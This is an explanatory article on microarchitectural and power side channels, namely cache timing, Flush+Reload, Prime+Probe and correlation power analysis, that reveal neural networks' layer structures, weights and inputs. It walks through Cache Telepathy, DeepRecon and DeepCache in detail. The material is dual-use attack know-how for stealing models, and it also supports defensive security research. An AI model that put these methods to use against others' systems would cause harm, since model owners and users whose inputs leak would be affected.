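# How caches, multiple instruction issue and other processor features leak information about neural networks

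## What a processor reveals about the network it runs

A side channel is an unintended route by which information leaves a computer. The time a processor takes to run a program, the data this leaves in fast memory and the current it draws all depend on what the program does. Side-channel analysis began in the 1990s with attacks that recovered secret keys from devices such as smart cards, as *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Around 2018 researchers began applying the same methods to neural networks. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) used a processor's cache to work out the layout of image-recognition networks, and the CSI NN project recovered trained weights from electromagnetic emissions.

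*Cache Telepathy* used a microarchitectural channel, and *CSI NN* used a physical one. A processor's microarchitecture is its particular design for carrying out instructions, including its caches, pipelines, execution units and power management. Programs on one processor share these parts, so one program can observe another through them, usually by measuring small differences in time. In a physical channel, an instrument records power consumption or electromagnetic (EM) emission.

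### Layers and matrix multiplication

Inference means running a trained neural network on new inputs. The network processes each input in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Most of the work in a layer is computing weighted sums. The processor multiplies each of the layer's inputs by a weight, a number fixed during training, and adds the product to a running total. This step is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to each total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

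In a fully connected layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. If the previous layer has N outputs and the current one has M neurons, the weights form an N × M matrix. A batch of B inputs forms a B × N matrix, with one input per row, so the whole layer is one matrix multiplication of the inputs by the weights.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so one filter might respond to edges and another to a texture. Most software turns this into a matrix multiplication too, as Yan and colleagues describe. Take an input of 56 × 56 points with 64 channels (values per point), and 128 filters that each cover 3 × 3 points across all 64 channels. Each filter holds 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The software writes each filter as a row, giving a 128 × 576 matrix. It then copies the patch of the input under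 each filter position into a column of 576 numbers. With a border of zeros one point wide, there are 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, so the second matrix is 576 × 3,136. The product of the two matrices has 128 rows, one per filter, and takes about 231 million MACs to compute.

Libraries perform this work with a routine called GEMM (general matrix multiplication), which accounts for most of the arithmetic and running time of inference. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that GEMM largely determines what leaks. Layer sizes determine the matrix sizes, so someone who learns that a processor has multiplied a 128 × 576 matrix by a 576 × 3,136 one knows a good deal about the layer.

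### Structure, weights, inputs and outputs

A model's structure is the types, order and sizes of its layers. Finding a good structure takes many training runs, so the structure is commercially valuable in itself. Knowing it also makes other attacks possible. Yan and colleagues point out that earlier methods for copying a network's weights through its query interface, or for testing whether a given record was in its training data, assumed that the attacker already knew the structure.

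The weights are the expensive part of a network. Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at more than $100 million. With both structure and weights, a thief can run the network without paying for its training, and can search it at leisure for inputs that make it fail. Rakin doubts that anyone will extract an exact copy of a large network through a side channel, and thinks a more plausible goal is a copy that behaves the same on the inputs of interest. Rakin also notes that many products now build on a known family of networks such as Llama. For those products, learning the structure may only require recognising the family, which makes the structure easier to discover and presumably less valuable.

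Inputs belong more to the user than to the network's owner. They may be medical scans, financial records or private messages, and a service that leaks them can break the law and lose customers. Outputs, such as a diagnosis, can be just as sensitive, but researchers have studied them less. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), lists only structure, weights and inputs as the attacker's objectives, although it also describes two attacks that reveal outputs. One extracts them through CPU caches. The other targets networks that save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The number of multiplications skipped depends on the input, so the running time helps to predict the network's output.

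### Caches

Main memory is slow compared with a processor core, so processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. A cache moves data in fixed-size blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long. It has a fixed number of sets, and a line's address determines which set can hold it. The number of lines that fit in a set is the cache's associativity. A "2-way" cache holds two lines per set.

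Maurice (2019), in *Introduction to micro-architectural attacks*, gives the example of a small cache with 8-byte lines, 16 sets and 2 ways, which holds 8 × 16 × 2 = 256 bytes. In the binary address 1011111110, the last three bits, 110, select a byte within the line. The next four, 1111, select set 15. The remaining bits, 101, are a tag that distinguishes this line from others that map to the same set. When a third line arrives in that set, the cache evicts one of the two already there, usually the least recently used.

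Real processors have several levels of cache. In the Intel Core i5-3470, which Yarom and Falkner used in *FLUSH+RELOAD* (2014), each of the four cores has a 32 KB first-level (L1) cache for data, another for instructions, and a 256 KB second-level cache. The cores share a 6 MB, 12-way last-level cache. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (Liu, Yarom and colleagues, 2015) reports that a read on Intel processors of that generation took about 4 clock cycles from L1, about 40 from the last-level cache, and more than 150 when it missed the last-level cache. A program can measure differences this large with an ordinary instruction that reads the processor's clock counter.

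The last-level cache on those processors was also inclusive, so it held a copy of everything in the smaller caches. Evicting a line from it also removed that line from every core's private caches. Without that property, a program could keep reading a line from its own L1 cache without being detected from another core.

### Pipelines, execution units and accelerators

A pipeline processes each instruction in stages, such as fetching, decoding, executing and storing the result, so the processor can decode one instruction while it executes another. Execution units are the circuits that carry out instructions. Some add integers, some multiply, and some load data from memory. A processor with multiple issue, also called a superscalar processor, can start two or more instructions in one clock cycle. Dual issue means it can start two.

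The gain from issuing several instructions at once depends on the program. Eight additions that each take one cycle need eight cycles on a single-issue core. A dual-issue core with two adders finishes them in four if they are independent, but still needs eight if each addition uses the result of the previous one. Running time therefore depends on which instructions are next to each other. Power does too, because the consumption of two instructions that start together adds up.

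Execution units also leak information when two programs compete for them. Many cores run two threads at once, and an attacker who sees multiplications in one thread suddenly slow down can infer that the other is multiplying. The survey *Memory Under Siege* (2025) lists a 2019 attack that used this kind of contention to obtain cryptographic keys on Intel processors.

Research on leakage from neural networks covers many kinds of hardware, most of which count as "accelerators" in the broad sense. In the narrowest sense, an accelerator is a dedicated chip, such as Google's tensor processing unit, or a design loaded onto a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA). The broader sense includes graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of small arithmetic units that run in parallel. It also includes the matrix units in some recent CPUs, which sit inside each core and multiply small matrices in a few instructions.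 A processor may switch off an idle matrix unit to save energy, which is called power gating, and an attacker can measure how long the unit takes to wake up. An ordinary CPU also counts when it runs the inference. Yan and colleagues noted that Facebook relied heavily on CPUs for inference in 2018.

A dedicated accelerator usually has a grid of identical MAC units at its centre. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple design in which each unit has a multiplier, an adder and a register for the running total. In this design, all the units receive the same input value at the same time, and each multiplies it by a different weight.

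### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Two methods account for most cache attacks on neural networks. In both, the victim is the program that runs the network and the attacker is another program on the same machine. Flush+Reload needs a piece of memory that both can read, typically the code of a mathematics library:

1. The attacker flushes one shared line, removing it from all caches with an instruction made for the purpose.
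2. The attacker waits while the victim runs.
3. The attacker reloads the line and times the read. A fast read means that the victim has used the line in the meantime; a slow one means that it has not.

Reads from the L1 cache are easy to tell from reads from memory by their timing. Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 of each. Nearly all the L1 reads took 44 cycles, including measurement time, while over 98% of the memory reads took between 270 and 290. They set the threshold at 120 cycles. Errors arise for reasons other than confusing the two timings. If the victim accesses the line just as the attacker reloads it, the attacker misses the access. Waiting longer between reloads makes this rarer but gives a coarser record. The processor may also fetch a line speculatively, before any program requests it.

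The method's main weakness is that it needs shared memory. Programs under one operating system commonly share a single copy of a library. Separate virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out, share memory only if the provider merges identical pages. In 2015, Liu and colleagues knew of no infrastructure provider that did so.

Prime+Probe does without shared memory. It goes back to work on the AES cipher, whose journal version is Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009), *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*. The attacker uses only its own data:

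1. The attacker primes a cache set by filling it with its own lines, twelve of them in a 12-way cache.
2. The attacker waits while the victim runs.
3. The attacker probes the set by reading its lines again and timing the reads. A slow probe means that some other program, probably the victim, has displaced at least one of them.

The probe fills the set again, so it also serves as the next prime. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2025), another advantage is that the method needs no flush instruction, which languages such as JavaScript do not offer.

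This freedom makes the attack less precise. A slow probe identifies only a cache set, which many lines of memory share, and any busy program on the machine can cause a slow probe. Liu and colleagues found that probing the last-level cache was about ten times slower than probing L1. They also had to work out which of their own addresses fell into which set, because the operating system hides physical addresses and Intel processors spread them across the cache using an undocumented formula. They did this by timing accesses to find which addresses pushed each other out of the cache.

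Both methods show which addresses the victim used and when, but not the values stored there. GEMM reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the weights are, so a cache attack on it reveals the model's structure but not its weights. An attacker can infer inputs and outputs only where the addresses the victim uses, or the code it runs, depend on them.

### Correlation power analysis

Power consumption, by contrast, depends on the numbers being processed. A circuit draws extra current when a signal switches from 0 to 1 or back, according to *Week 4* (2026), a UNSW lecture on power analysis. Two measures approximate this effect. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of its bits that are 1, so 1100 0000 has weight 2. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that differ. In an example from George Mason University's *Running Correlation Power Analysis*, a register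 changes from 0000 0011 to 0000 0101, so two bits flip and the distance is 2. The two measures are equal when the register starts at zero.

Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004), assumed a straight-line relation, W = aH + b, where W is the measured power, H the Hamming distance, a the gain, and b everything else the chip is doing. Correlation power analysis (CPA) rests on this model. The attacker records a trace, a series of measurements during one run, for each of many known inputs. The attacker then guesses a secret value, predicts H for every input, and computes how closely predictions and measurements move together:

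ρ = cov(W, H) / (σ_W · σ_H)

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker selects the guess with the strongest correlation.

Suppose a device multiplies a known input by a secret weight and stores the product in an empty register. The attacker sends five inputs, reads the power at the moment of storing (in arbitrary units), and tests the guesses 3, 5 and 7. The last three columns hold the Hamming weight of input times guess:

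| Input | Power reading | Guess 3 | Guess 5 | Guess 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 17 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation | | −0.44 | 0.97 | −0.31 |

Guesses of 5 and 10 for the weight both score exactly 0.97, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits to the left and leaves the number of 1s unchanged. To tell them apart, the attacker can look at a later step, when the register already holds a running total and the number of flipped bits also depends on that total.

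CPA is effective because it recovers secrets one at a time. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so a layer with a thousand weights requires a thousand small searches instead of one impossibly large one. Parallel hardware makes the attack somewhat harder because all the other MAC units add their own power consumption to the reading. In simulations by Brosch and colleagues, the signal from one unit approached zero relative to the rest once more than 16 ran together.

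Networks resist CPA in ways that ciphers do not. Qaiss and colleagues gave a simulated attacker perfect, noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a full AES key, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple network. One cause is rounding, because networks often compute with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. Adding a small product to a running total of that size may not change the total, so several different weights can lead to the same stored value. Building a working imitation of the network took far fewer traces than recovering its exact weights.

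### The co-located program and the person with a probe

The usual attacker on a microarchitectural channel is a co-located program, which runs on the same processor or machine as the victim. It needs no administrator rights or contact with the hardware. It might be another customer's virtual machine, a malicious app, or a script in a web page. Some cloud services let customers upload their own code for inference, which Yan and colleagues saw as a convenient way to disguise an attack. To watch a private L1 cache, the program generally has to share a core with the victim, but it can watch the last-level cache from any core in the same processor package (Deng, Liu and colleagues, *ZKCache*, 2026). The attacker usually also needs to know which software the victim runs, but this is seldom much of an obstacle because the popular machine-learning frameworks are public.

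An attacker who uses a physical channel has the device in hand, perhaps a smart camera or a drone bought in a shop. The attacker connects a current sensor to its supply or places an EM probe near the chip, and records the traces with an oscilloscope. Brosch and colleagues assume that the attacker may choose the inputs but does not tamper with the device and cannot copy the network directly out of its memory. The attacker can take as long as needed, because nobody else is watching the device and it can be made to repeat the same computation any number of times.

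Some power attacks do not require physical access to the chip. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on FPGAs rented in the cloud that stole a network's inputs remotely through power consumption. Where a chip offers power readings to software, or lets a customer build a sensor on it, a co-located program can do part of what an attacker with a probe can do. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats power and EM attacks as requiring physical access, which is true when the attacker uses an external probe.

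## Cache Telepathy and the sizes of a network's matrices

Two attacks from 2018, DeepRecon and *Cache Telepathy*, used CPU caches to learn the structure of modern neural networks. A framework such as TensorFlow runs a network one layer at a time and calls a mathematics library for the heavy arithmetic. DeepRecon monitored the framework, which reveals the types and order of the layers. *Cache Telepathy* also recovered the layers' sizes by monitoring the library.

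### Counting layers from function calls

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepRecon, an attack built on Flush+Reload. The attacker and the victim are ordinary programs under one operating system, so they share a single copy of TensorFlow. TensorFlow has a function for each kind of operation and calls it once for every such operation in the network. The attacker studies the public source code, chooses ten functions, and repeatedly flushes and reloads their code while the victim runs.

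Two of the ten functions show when a query begins and how many layers the victim is updating, if it is training. The other eight each give a structural attribute:

- convolutional layers
- fully connected layers
- ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero
- softmax operations, which turn the final outputs into probabilities
- max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping the largest value in each small patch
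- average-pooling layers, which keep the average instead
- merges, which add the outputs of two layers
- bias additions, which add a constant to each output

Hong and colleagues tried this on 13 image-recognition networks, using an Intel i7-4600M processor with a 4 MB last-level cache. The average counts over ten single queries differed from the true ones by a total of 1.1 out of 62 for VGG19 and 2.3 out of about 170 for ResNet50. The counts were much less accurate for some other networks. The attacker counted an average of 98.7 merges in ResNet101, which has 32, and 62.9 ReLUs in InceptionV3, which has 76.

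Errors like these matter less for recognising a known network, because they hardly changed between sets of observations. Hong and colleagues trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on 50 observations of each network. On average, the trees identified the right network out of 13 about 90% of the time and the right family 99% of the time. Identifying the network may be enough for an attacker if the target product is built on a published one.

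The calls do not reveal the size of a layer. TensorFlow calls its convolution function once per layer, and the attacker sees the same line of code enter the cache whether the layer has 64 filters or 512. Two networks that differ only in their numbers of filters therefore produce the same sequence of calls. Hong and colleagues could still rebuild VGG16 and ResNet50 because they knew how these families arrange their layers. In ResNet50, they divided the calls into blocks and identified which of the two standard types each block was by whether it had three or four convolutional layers. This method does not work for a network of unknown design.

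### How a library divides a matrix multiplication

*Cache Telepathy* gets the sizes from GEMM. Suppose the library multiplies an m × k matrix A by a k × n matrix B. If it worked straight through two large matrices, the cache would evict most numbers before the library reused them. OpenBLAS, a widely used open-source library, therefore cuts A into blocks of P × Q numbers and B into blocks of Q × R. It copies each block into a compact buffer, a step called packing, and does as much work as it can with the block before moving on.

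Yan and colleagues give P = 512, Q = 256 and R = 16,384 for double-precision numbers on their test machine. In principle, a block of A should fit in the second-level cache and a block of B in the last-level cache. These sizes don't follow that rule closely, since 512 × 256 double-precision numbers take 1 MB and the machine's second-level cache holds 256 KB. For the attack, the sizes only have to be fixed and public.

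Three nested loops work through the blocks. The number of passes through each one follows from a single dimension, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

- outer loop: ⌈n / R⌉ passes
- middle loop: ⌈k / Q⌉ passes
- inner loop: ⌈m / P⌉ passes

When a dimension is not a multiple of the block size, OpenBLAS divides what is left equally between the last two passes instead of leaving a small remainder for the last one.

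Three functions do the work inside the loops. One, itcopy, packs a block of A. Another, oncopy, packs part of a block of B, in strips 24 columns wide. The third, kernel, multiplies what the other two have packed. Each pass of the middle loop produces the same pattern of calls:

1. The library calls itcopy once.
2. It calls oncopy and kernel in turn, once for each strip of B. This completes the first pass of the inner loop.
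3. It calls itcopy and kernel once more for each remaining pass of the inner loop.

An attacker who can see these calls can count the passes. Yan and colleagues found that the instructions that start the loops lie in the same cache line or very close together, so an attacker cannot tell the loops apart by watching those instructions. The three functions are further apart in memory. In each function, they watched an instruction that repeats many times per call, so that a real call produces a cluster of cache hits, which is easy to distinguish from a stray hit. They did not watch a function's first instruction, because the processor sometimes fetches it after wrongly predicting what the program will do next.

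### A worked example

Take a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, 128 input channels, 256 filters and an output of 28 × 28 points. Each filter has 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights, and there are 28 × 28 = 784 positions. With one row per position and one column per filter, the library multiplies a 784 × 1,152 matrix by a 1,152 × 256 matrix. (The example in the previous section put the filters in rows instead, which gives the same arithmetic.)

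In this layer the pattern of calls repeats five times. Each repetition has one call to itcopy, eleven pairs of oncopy and kernel, and one pair of itcopy and kernel. With the block sizes above, the attacker can conclude the following:

| Dimension | Meaning | Block size | What the attacker counts | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 784 | Output positions | 512 | 2 inner passes | 513 to 1,024 |
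| k = 1,152 | Weights per filter | 256 | 5 middle passes | 1,025 to 1,280 |
| n = 256 | Filters | 16,384, in strips of 24 | 1 outer pass, 11 strips | 241 to 264 |

The number of repetitions is the number of outer passes multiplied by the number of middle passes. There can be only one outer pass here, because a matrix wide enough to need two outer passes would produce hundreds of strips in each.

Timing narrows the range for k. The first three middle passes each cover 256 of the 1,152, and the last two split the remaining 384 into 192 each. If time is proportional to block size, the last pass takes 0.75 times as long as a full one. The attacker computes k = 3 × 256 + 2 × 0.75 × 256 = 1,152.

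This does not work for m because the two inner passes cover 392 rows each, which leaves no full pass to compare them with. Every value of m from 513 to 1,024 gives the same counts. The same problem arises whenever m or k is no more than twice its block size. It arose in the experiments, where Yan and colleagues measured a range of 524 to 1,536 for one ResNet-50 layer whose true m was 784. The upper limit is twice 768, not twice 512, so the networks probably used different block sizes from the ones quoted, perhaps because they computed in single precision.

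The attacker then uses what is known about networks to turn the ranges into layer sizes:

- **Number of filters.** Yan and colleagues assumed that designers choose multiples of 64. The only multiple of 64 between 241 and 264 is 256.
- **Filter size.** The number of input channels equals the number of filters in the previous layer, here 128. Dividing 1,152 by 128 gives 9, so the filters are 3 × 3. Even without timing, 1,152 is the only number from 1,025 to 1,280 that is 128 times a whole square, so a moderate timing error does no harm.
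- **Output size.** Suppose the attacker has already found that the previous layer's output had 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions. Shrinking an image by a whole number in each direction divides the positions by 4, 9, 16 and so on. Only 3,136 / 4 = 784 lies in the range for m.

The attacker still cannot tell whether a pooling layer halved the width and height or the filters moved two points at a time (a stride of 2). Both produce matrices of the same sizes, so the attacker must keep both candidates.

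The counts reveal more than the total running time would. The layer in the previous section, with 128 filters and a 56 × 56 output, takes exactly as many MACs as this one, about 231 million. Its loops would have seven inner passes, three middle passes and six strips, compared with two, five and eleven here.

### Finding the connections

Layers do not always form a simple chain. ResNets contain shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. This addition is not a matrix multiplication, but it takes time, so it lengthens the gap between two calls to GEMM. Yan and colleagues looked for gaps that were longer than the matrix sizes would explain. To find where a shortcut began, they used the fact that a network can add two outputs only if they have the same dimensions.

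This method recovered all the connections between layers in the first of ResNet-50's four types of module. It failed in the third and fourth, where the matrices are so small that the extra addition hardly changes the gap. Filter sizes also helped rule out connections, because a filter's width must be a whole number. If two layers would need a filter 2.5 points wide to fit together, one does not feed the other.

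### Candidates before and after the attack

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on a Dell workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon E3 processor and an 8 MB last-level cache. The victims were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, running on a single thread in the Keras and Theano frameworks. The attacker ran on a different core under the same operating system and checked one address in itcopy and one in oncopy every 2,000 clock cycles.

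The victim programs used either OpenBLAS or MKL, Intel's mathematics library. MKL's source code is not public, so Yan and colleagues analysed the compiled code and found the same pattern of calls under other function names. To learn the block sizes, they enlarged a matrix step by step until the library made one more pass.

Yan and colleagues tried both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe. Flush+Reload produced only a few scattered false hits. Prime+Probe produced long runs of false signals, because the cache does not always evict the line the attacker expects. They removed most of these by discarding clusters that were too short or did not match the regular timing of the calls.

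The table shows how many candidate structures remained:

| Method and library | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | more than 5.4 × 10¹² | more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The number of candidate architectures before the attack depends heavily on how one counts. Yan and colleagues allowed 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter sizes, so a convolutional layer has 352 possible configurations. VGG-16 repeats five distinct convolutional layers, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², candidates. In the 2018 version of the paper, they counted all 16 layers and started from 4 × 10³⁵. Both versions ended with 16 candidates, which is a better measure of the danger than the size of the reduction.

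An attacker can identify the right architecture among the remaining candidates by training each one and comparing it with the victim. Yan and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,000 for the 16 VGG-16 candidates and $74,000 for the 512 ResNet-50 candidates, assuming two days per network on a GPU that costs $3 an hour. With MKL and Flush+Reload, training the ResNet-50 candidates would cost more than $884,000.

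The worst result for the attacker, 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates, comes from how MKL handles small matrices. It skips the packing and uses a single loop, from which Prime+Probe could not extract useful information. Without ResNet-50's fourth module, 41,472 candidates would remain. This weakness matters in practice because most cloud providers disable page merging, according to Yan and colleagues. An attacker who rents a virtual machine would therefore usually depend on Prime+Probe, and a victim on an Intel processor may well use MKL.

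### What the attack cannot recover

Cache Telepathy does not reveal the weights or inputs, because GEMM works the same way whatever their values. Hong and colleagues confirmed this for TensorFlow by varying both and recording which lines of code ran. They suspected that any cache attack that monitors instructions has this limit.

*Cache Telepathy* also only partly identifies activation functions, the simple functions applied after each weighted sum. Sigmoid and tanh generally use the system's standard mathematics library and ReLU does not, so an attacker who watches that library can recognise ReLU but cannot tell sigmoid from tanh this way. This matters little, because most convolutional layers use ReLU or something close to it. Non-square filters cause more trouble, because a 2 × 4 filter and a 1 × 8 filter have the same number of weights.

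The attacker must run on the same processor chip as the victim and must know which library the victim uses and its block sizes. The figures above are for networks with square filters and numbers of filters that are assumed to be multiples of 64. A network with unusual sizes would leave the attacker with more candidates or lead to a wrong one.

Changing the software to reduce the leakage slows inference. A library without blocks would be far too slow, and Yan and colleagues judged that a simpler blocking scheme would make the attack only slightly harder. Hong and colleagues ran a tiny decoy network beside the victim, so that the attacker saw the calls of both. This raised the total error in the counts for ResNet50 from 2.9 to between 1,282 and 2,211. Hong and colleagues called the defence reasonable, but it increased inference time from about 18 seconds to between 24 and 26.

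### Later attacks

DeepRecon and the published *Cache Telepathy* results both relied on knowing the network's family or common design habits. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) removed much of this dependence in *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time* by combining the two approaches. They recorded the framework's function calls, the time each operation took and the number of calls to GEMM. The attacker first runs the same framework on similar hardware and tabulates the times and counts for many layer sizes. This table can also help where the loop counts are ambiguous, since a multiplication with 784 rows takes less time than one with 1,000 even if both need two passes.

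The method was tested on MalConv, a malware detector with an unusual way of preparing its input, and on ProxylessNAS-CPU, a network whose structure was found by automated search. The function calls show where two branches of a network join but not where they split, so the attacker first lists every arrangement that fits the calls. This gave 20 candidates for MalConv and 180,224 for ProxylessNAS-CPU. The attacker then discards any whose layer sizes conflict with the measurements or each other. In one layer, for instance, the attacker counted 143 calls to GEMM, which pointed to 142 or 144 channels, and the true number was 144. One candidate remained for each network, and both were exactly right.

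Hong and colleagues needed 12 hours of CPU time to reconstruct ProxylessNAS-CPU, whereas they estimated that an automated search from scratch would take 40,000 GPU hours. The attacker had to know which kinds of layers and blocks the search could choose from. The method also still depended on shared memory because it used Flush+Reload.

GANRED, by Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava, appeared at a cloud-security workshop in November 2020, according to the University of Maryland's *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award*. Its attack removes the need for a shared library and doesn't require a view of particular functions. The attacker builds a second network and adjusts its structure until its effect on the cache over time matches the victim's. The attack recovered the structures of AlexNet and three versions of VGG, which are all simple chains of layers without the shortcuts that made ResNet-50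 harder.

More recent attacks work under different conditions from those of 2018. DeepCache (Liu et al., 2024) targets networks compiled into standalone programs. *SLAC* (2026) describes attacks in which a program on the CPU observes the GPU through a cache the two share on Apple's chips.

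## DeepCache, ZKCache and models that share no library

DeepRecon and *Cache Telepathy* monitored particular functions in shared code that the attacker could study beforehand. A network compiled into a standalone program has no such code, but Liu, Yuan and colleagues found in *DeepCache* (2024) that the compiler's optimisations still leave a recognisable pattern in the cache. Deng and colleagues later aimed a related attack, ZKCache, at programs that prove a network's answer is correct while keeping the network secret.

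### What a deep-learning compiler does

Instead of calling a general-purpose library, a deep-learning compiler generates machine code for one particular network in advance. Chen, Moreau and colleagues (2018), in *TVM*, describe a widely used example, which works in three steps:

1. The compiler reads the network as a graph of operators, which are single operations such as a convolution or a pooling step. It computes anything constant in advance and fuses neighbouring operators. A convolution and the ReLU after it, for instance, become one piece of code that doesn't need to store the result in between.
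2. For each fused operator, it generates many versions of the code with different loop orders and block sizes. It chooses among them with a model trained to predict which will run fastest on the target processor.
3. It packs the chosen code and the weights into a module that is ready to run.

Chen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.2 to 3.8 times over frameworks that used hand-tuned libraries. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) tested PyTorch's compiler on an Nvidia GPU and found speedups of up to 8.21 times for networks with many operations to fuse, but little improvement for others.

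Glow, a compiler from Meta, can save a network as a "bundle", which *Creating standalone executable bundles* describes as a self-contained compiled model. The earlier attacks fail on such a program for different reasons. Flush+Reload has no shared line to flush, because the arithmetic code is inside the victim's own executable. Counting GEMM loops, as Yan and colleagues did, requires known functions, but the code in a bundle differs for every network and the attacker cannot read it. GANRED needs neither shared lines nor known functions, but it relies on an operator using the cache in much the same way in any network, and compilers fuse and tune operators differently from one network to the next.

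A compiled model can still share libraries or memory with other programs. TVM can hand parts of a network to vendor libraries such as cuDNN, according to Apache TVM's *Design and Architecture*. Cloud hosts can also make virtual machines share memory by merging identical pages. *Unveiling Single-Bit-Flip Attacks on DNN Executables* (2023) used this merging to corrupt a compiled network from another virtual machine. Because the pages must be identical, merging helps an attacker who already has part of the same executable.

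An attacker who has the whole file can do far more. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a tool that recovers complete models, including their weights, from compiled networks taken from edge devices. The DeepCache attacker never sees the file, but can send queries to the network, knows which compiler produced it, and runs an ordinary program on the same processor.

### How optimised code identifies a layer

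Liu and colleagues give the example of a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 filters of size 3 × 3 and a 14 × 14 output. Like OpenBLAS, the compiler divides the work into blocks that fit the cache better.

The compiler splits the 256 filters into 8 groups of 32 and each output row of 14 points into two halves of 7. The program then computes one block of 7 points for 32 filters at a time, for a total of 8 × 14 × 2 = 224 blocks. The compiler also splits the 128 input channels into 16 groups of 8 and stores the weights in the order in which the loops read them, so one vector instruction can multiply four neighbouring numbers at once.

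Within a block, the program accesses the same small group of addresses many times. It then does similar work on the next block, so a cache recording shows a repeating pattern. Liu and colleagues describe each operator by this pattern and the number of repetitions. The compiler chooses block sizes to suit the layer and the surrounding network, so layers of different sizes usually differ in pattern or number of repetitions. As with GEMM, the weights' values don't affect the loops, so the attack does not reveal them.

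### From noisy recordings to operators

The attacker records cache activity with Prime+Probe. Each round gives a row of 0s and 1s, one digit for each monitored cache set. A round can take thousands of clock cycles, and later accesses in that time hide earlier ones, so the attacker cannot read the loops directly from the recording.

Liu and colleagues trained one neural network to recognise the pattern by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place similar things close together. The network F converts a piece of a recording into a list of 128 numbers. For a recording x, the estimated probability that it came from operator i is

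P(i | x) = exp(F(xᵢ) · F(x)) / Σₖ exp(F(xₖ) · F(x))

Here xᵢ is a reference recording of operator i, the sum runs over all operators in the training batch, and the dot product F(xᵢ) · F(x) is larger when the two lists are more alike. Training raises this probability for a second recording of operator i and lowers it for recordings of other operators. The noise differs between two recordings of the same operator, so the network learns to ignore it.

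The attacker counts the repetitions using a second network that detects anomalies. This network compresses the recording and then reconstructs it. Most rows lie inside a pattern and differ only slightly from the row before, so the network learns to reconstruct them well. It reconstructs the jumps between repetitions poorly because they are rare in its training data, and the attacker counts these failures.

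The attacker then looks up the closest match in a database made by compiling and recording known operators. Each entry gives the operator's type, its settings (such as filter size, number of filters and stride) and the layout of its weights in memory. Supporting a new kind of operator only requires new entries.

### How much DeepCache recovered

Liu and colleagues took 372 operators from 30 image-recognition networks and compiled them with TVM and Glow. They kept the two victims, VGG16 and ResNet18, out of the training data. The test machine had an Intel Core i7-9700K with a 32 KB L1 data cache in each core and a shared 12 MB last-level cache. They monitored only 64 sets of the last-level cache because checking every set would have taken too long per round.

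| Cache | Compiler | Victim | Operator types | Settings | Weight layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | TVM | ResNet18 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| L1 | TVM | VGG16 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 100% |
| L1 | Glow | ResNet18 | 94.4% | 71.9% | 71.0% |
| L1 | Glow | VGG16 | 81.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Last-level | TVM | ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Last-level | TVM | VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last-level | Glow | ResNet18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
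| Last-level | Glow | VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are small samples. Each network has only about 20 operators, so one mistake changes the figure for operator types by about five points.

The last-level cache gave better results than the L1 cache, although it is slower to probe. Liu and colleagues traced nine of 12 errors in the L1 results to recordings in which nearly every set appeared busy. In one convolution compiled by Glow, the inner loop runs 512 times and reads two new cache lines each time. The L1 cache holds 512 lines, so the loop fills it twice, and a slow probe shows only that the victim has used the whole cache. The loop is far too small to fill the last-level cache, so its pattern remains visible there.

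Poor optimisation therefore gave Glow's programs some accidental protection against the L1 attack. Liu and colleagues expected this protection to disappear as Glow's developers improved the compiler. That now looks unlikely, because the project's code repository has been read-only since July 2025.

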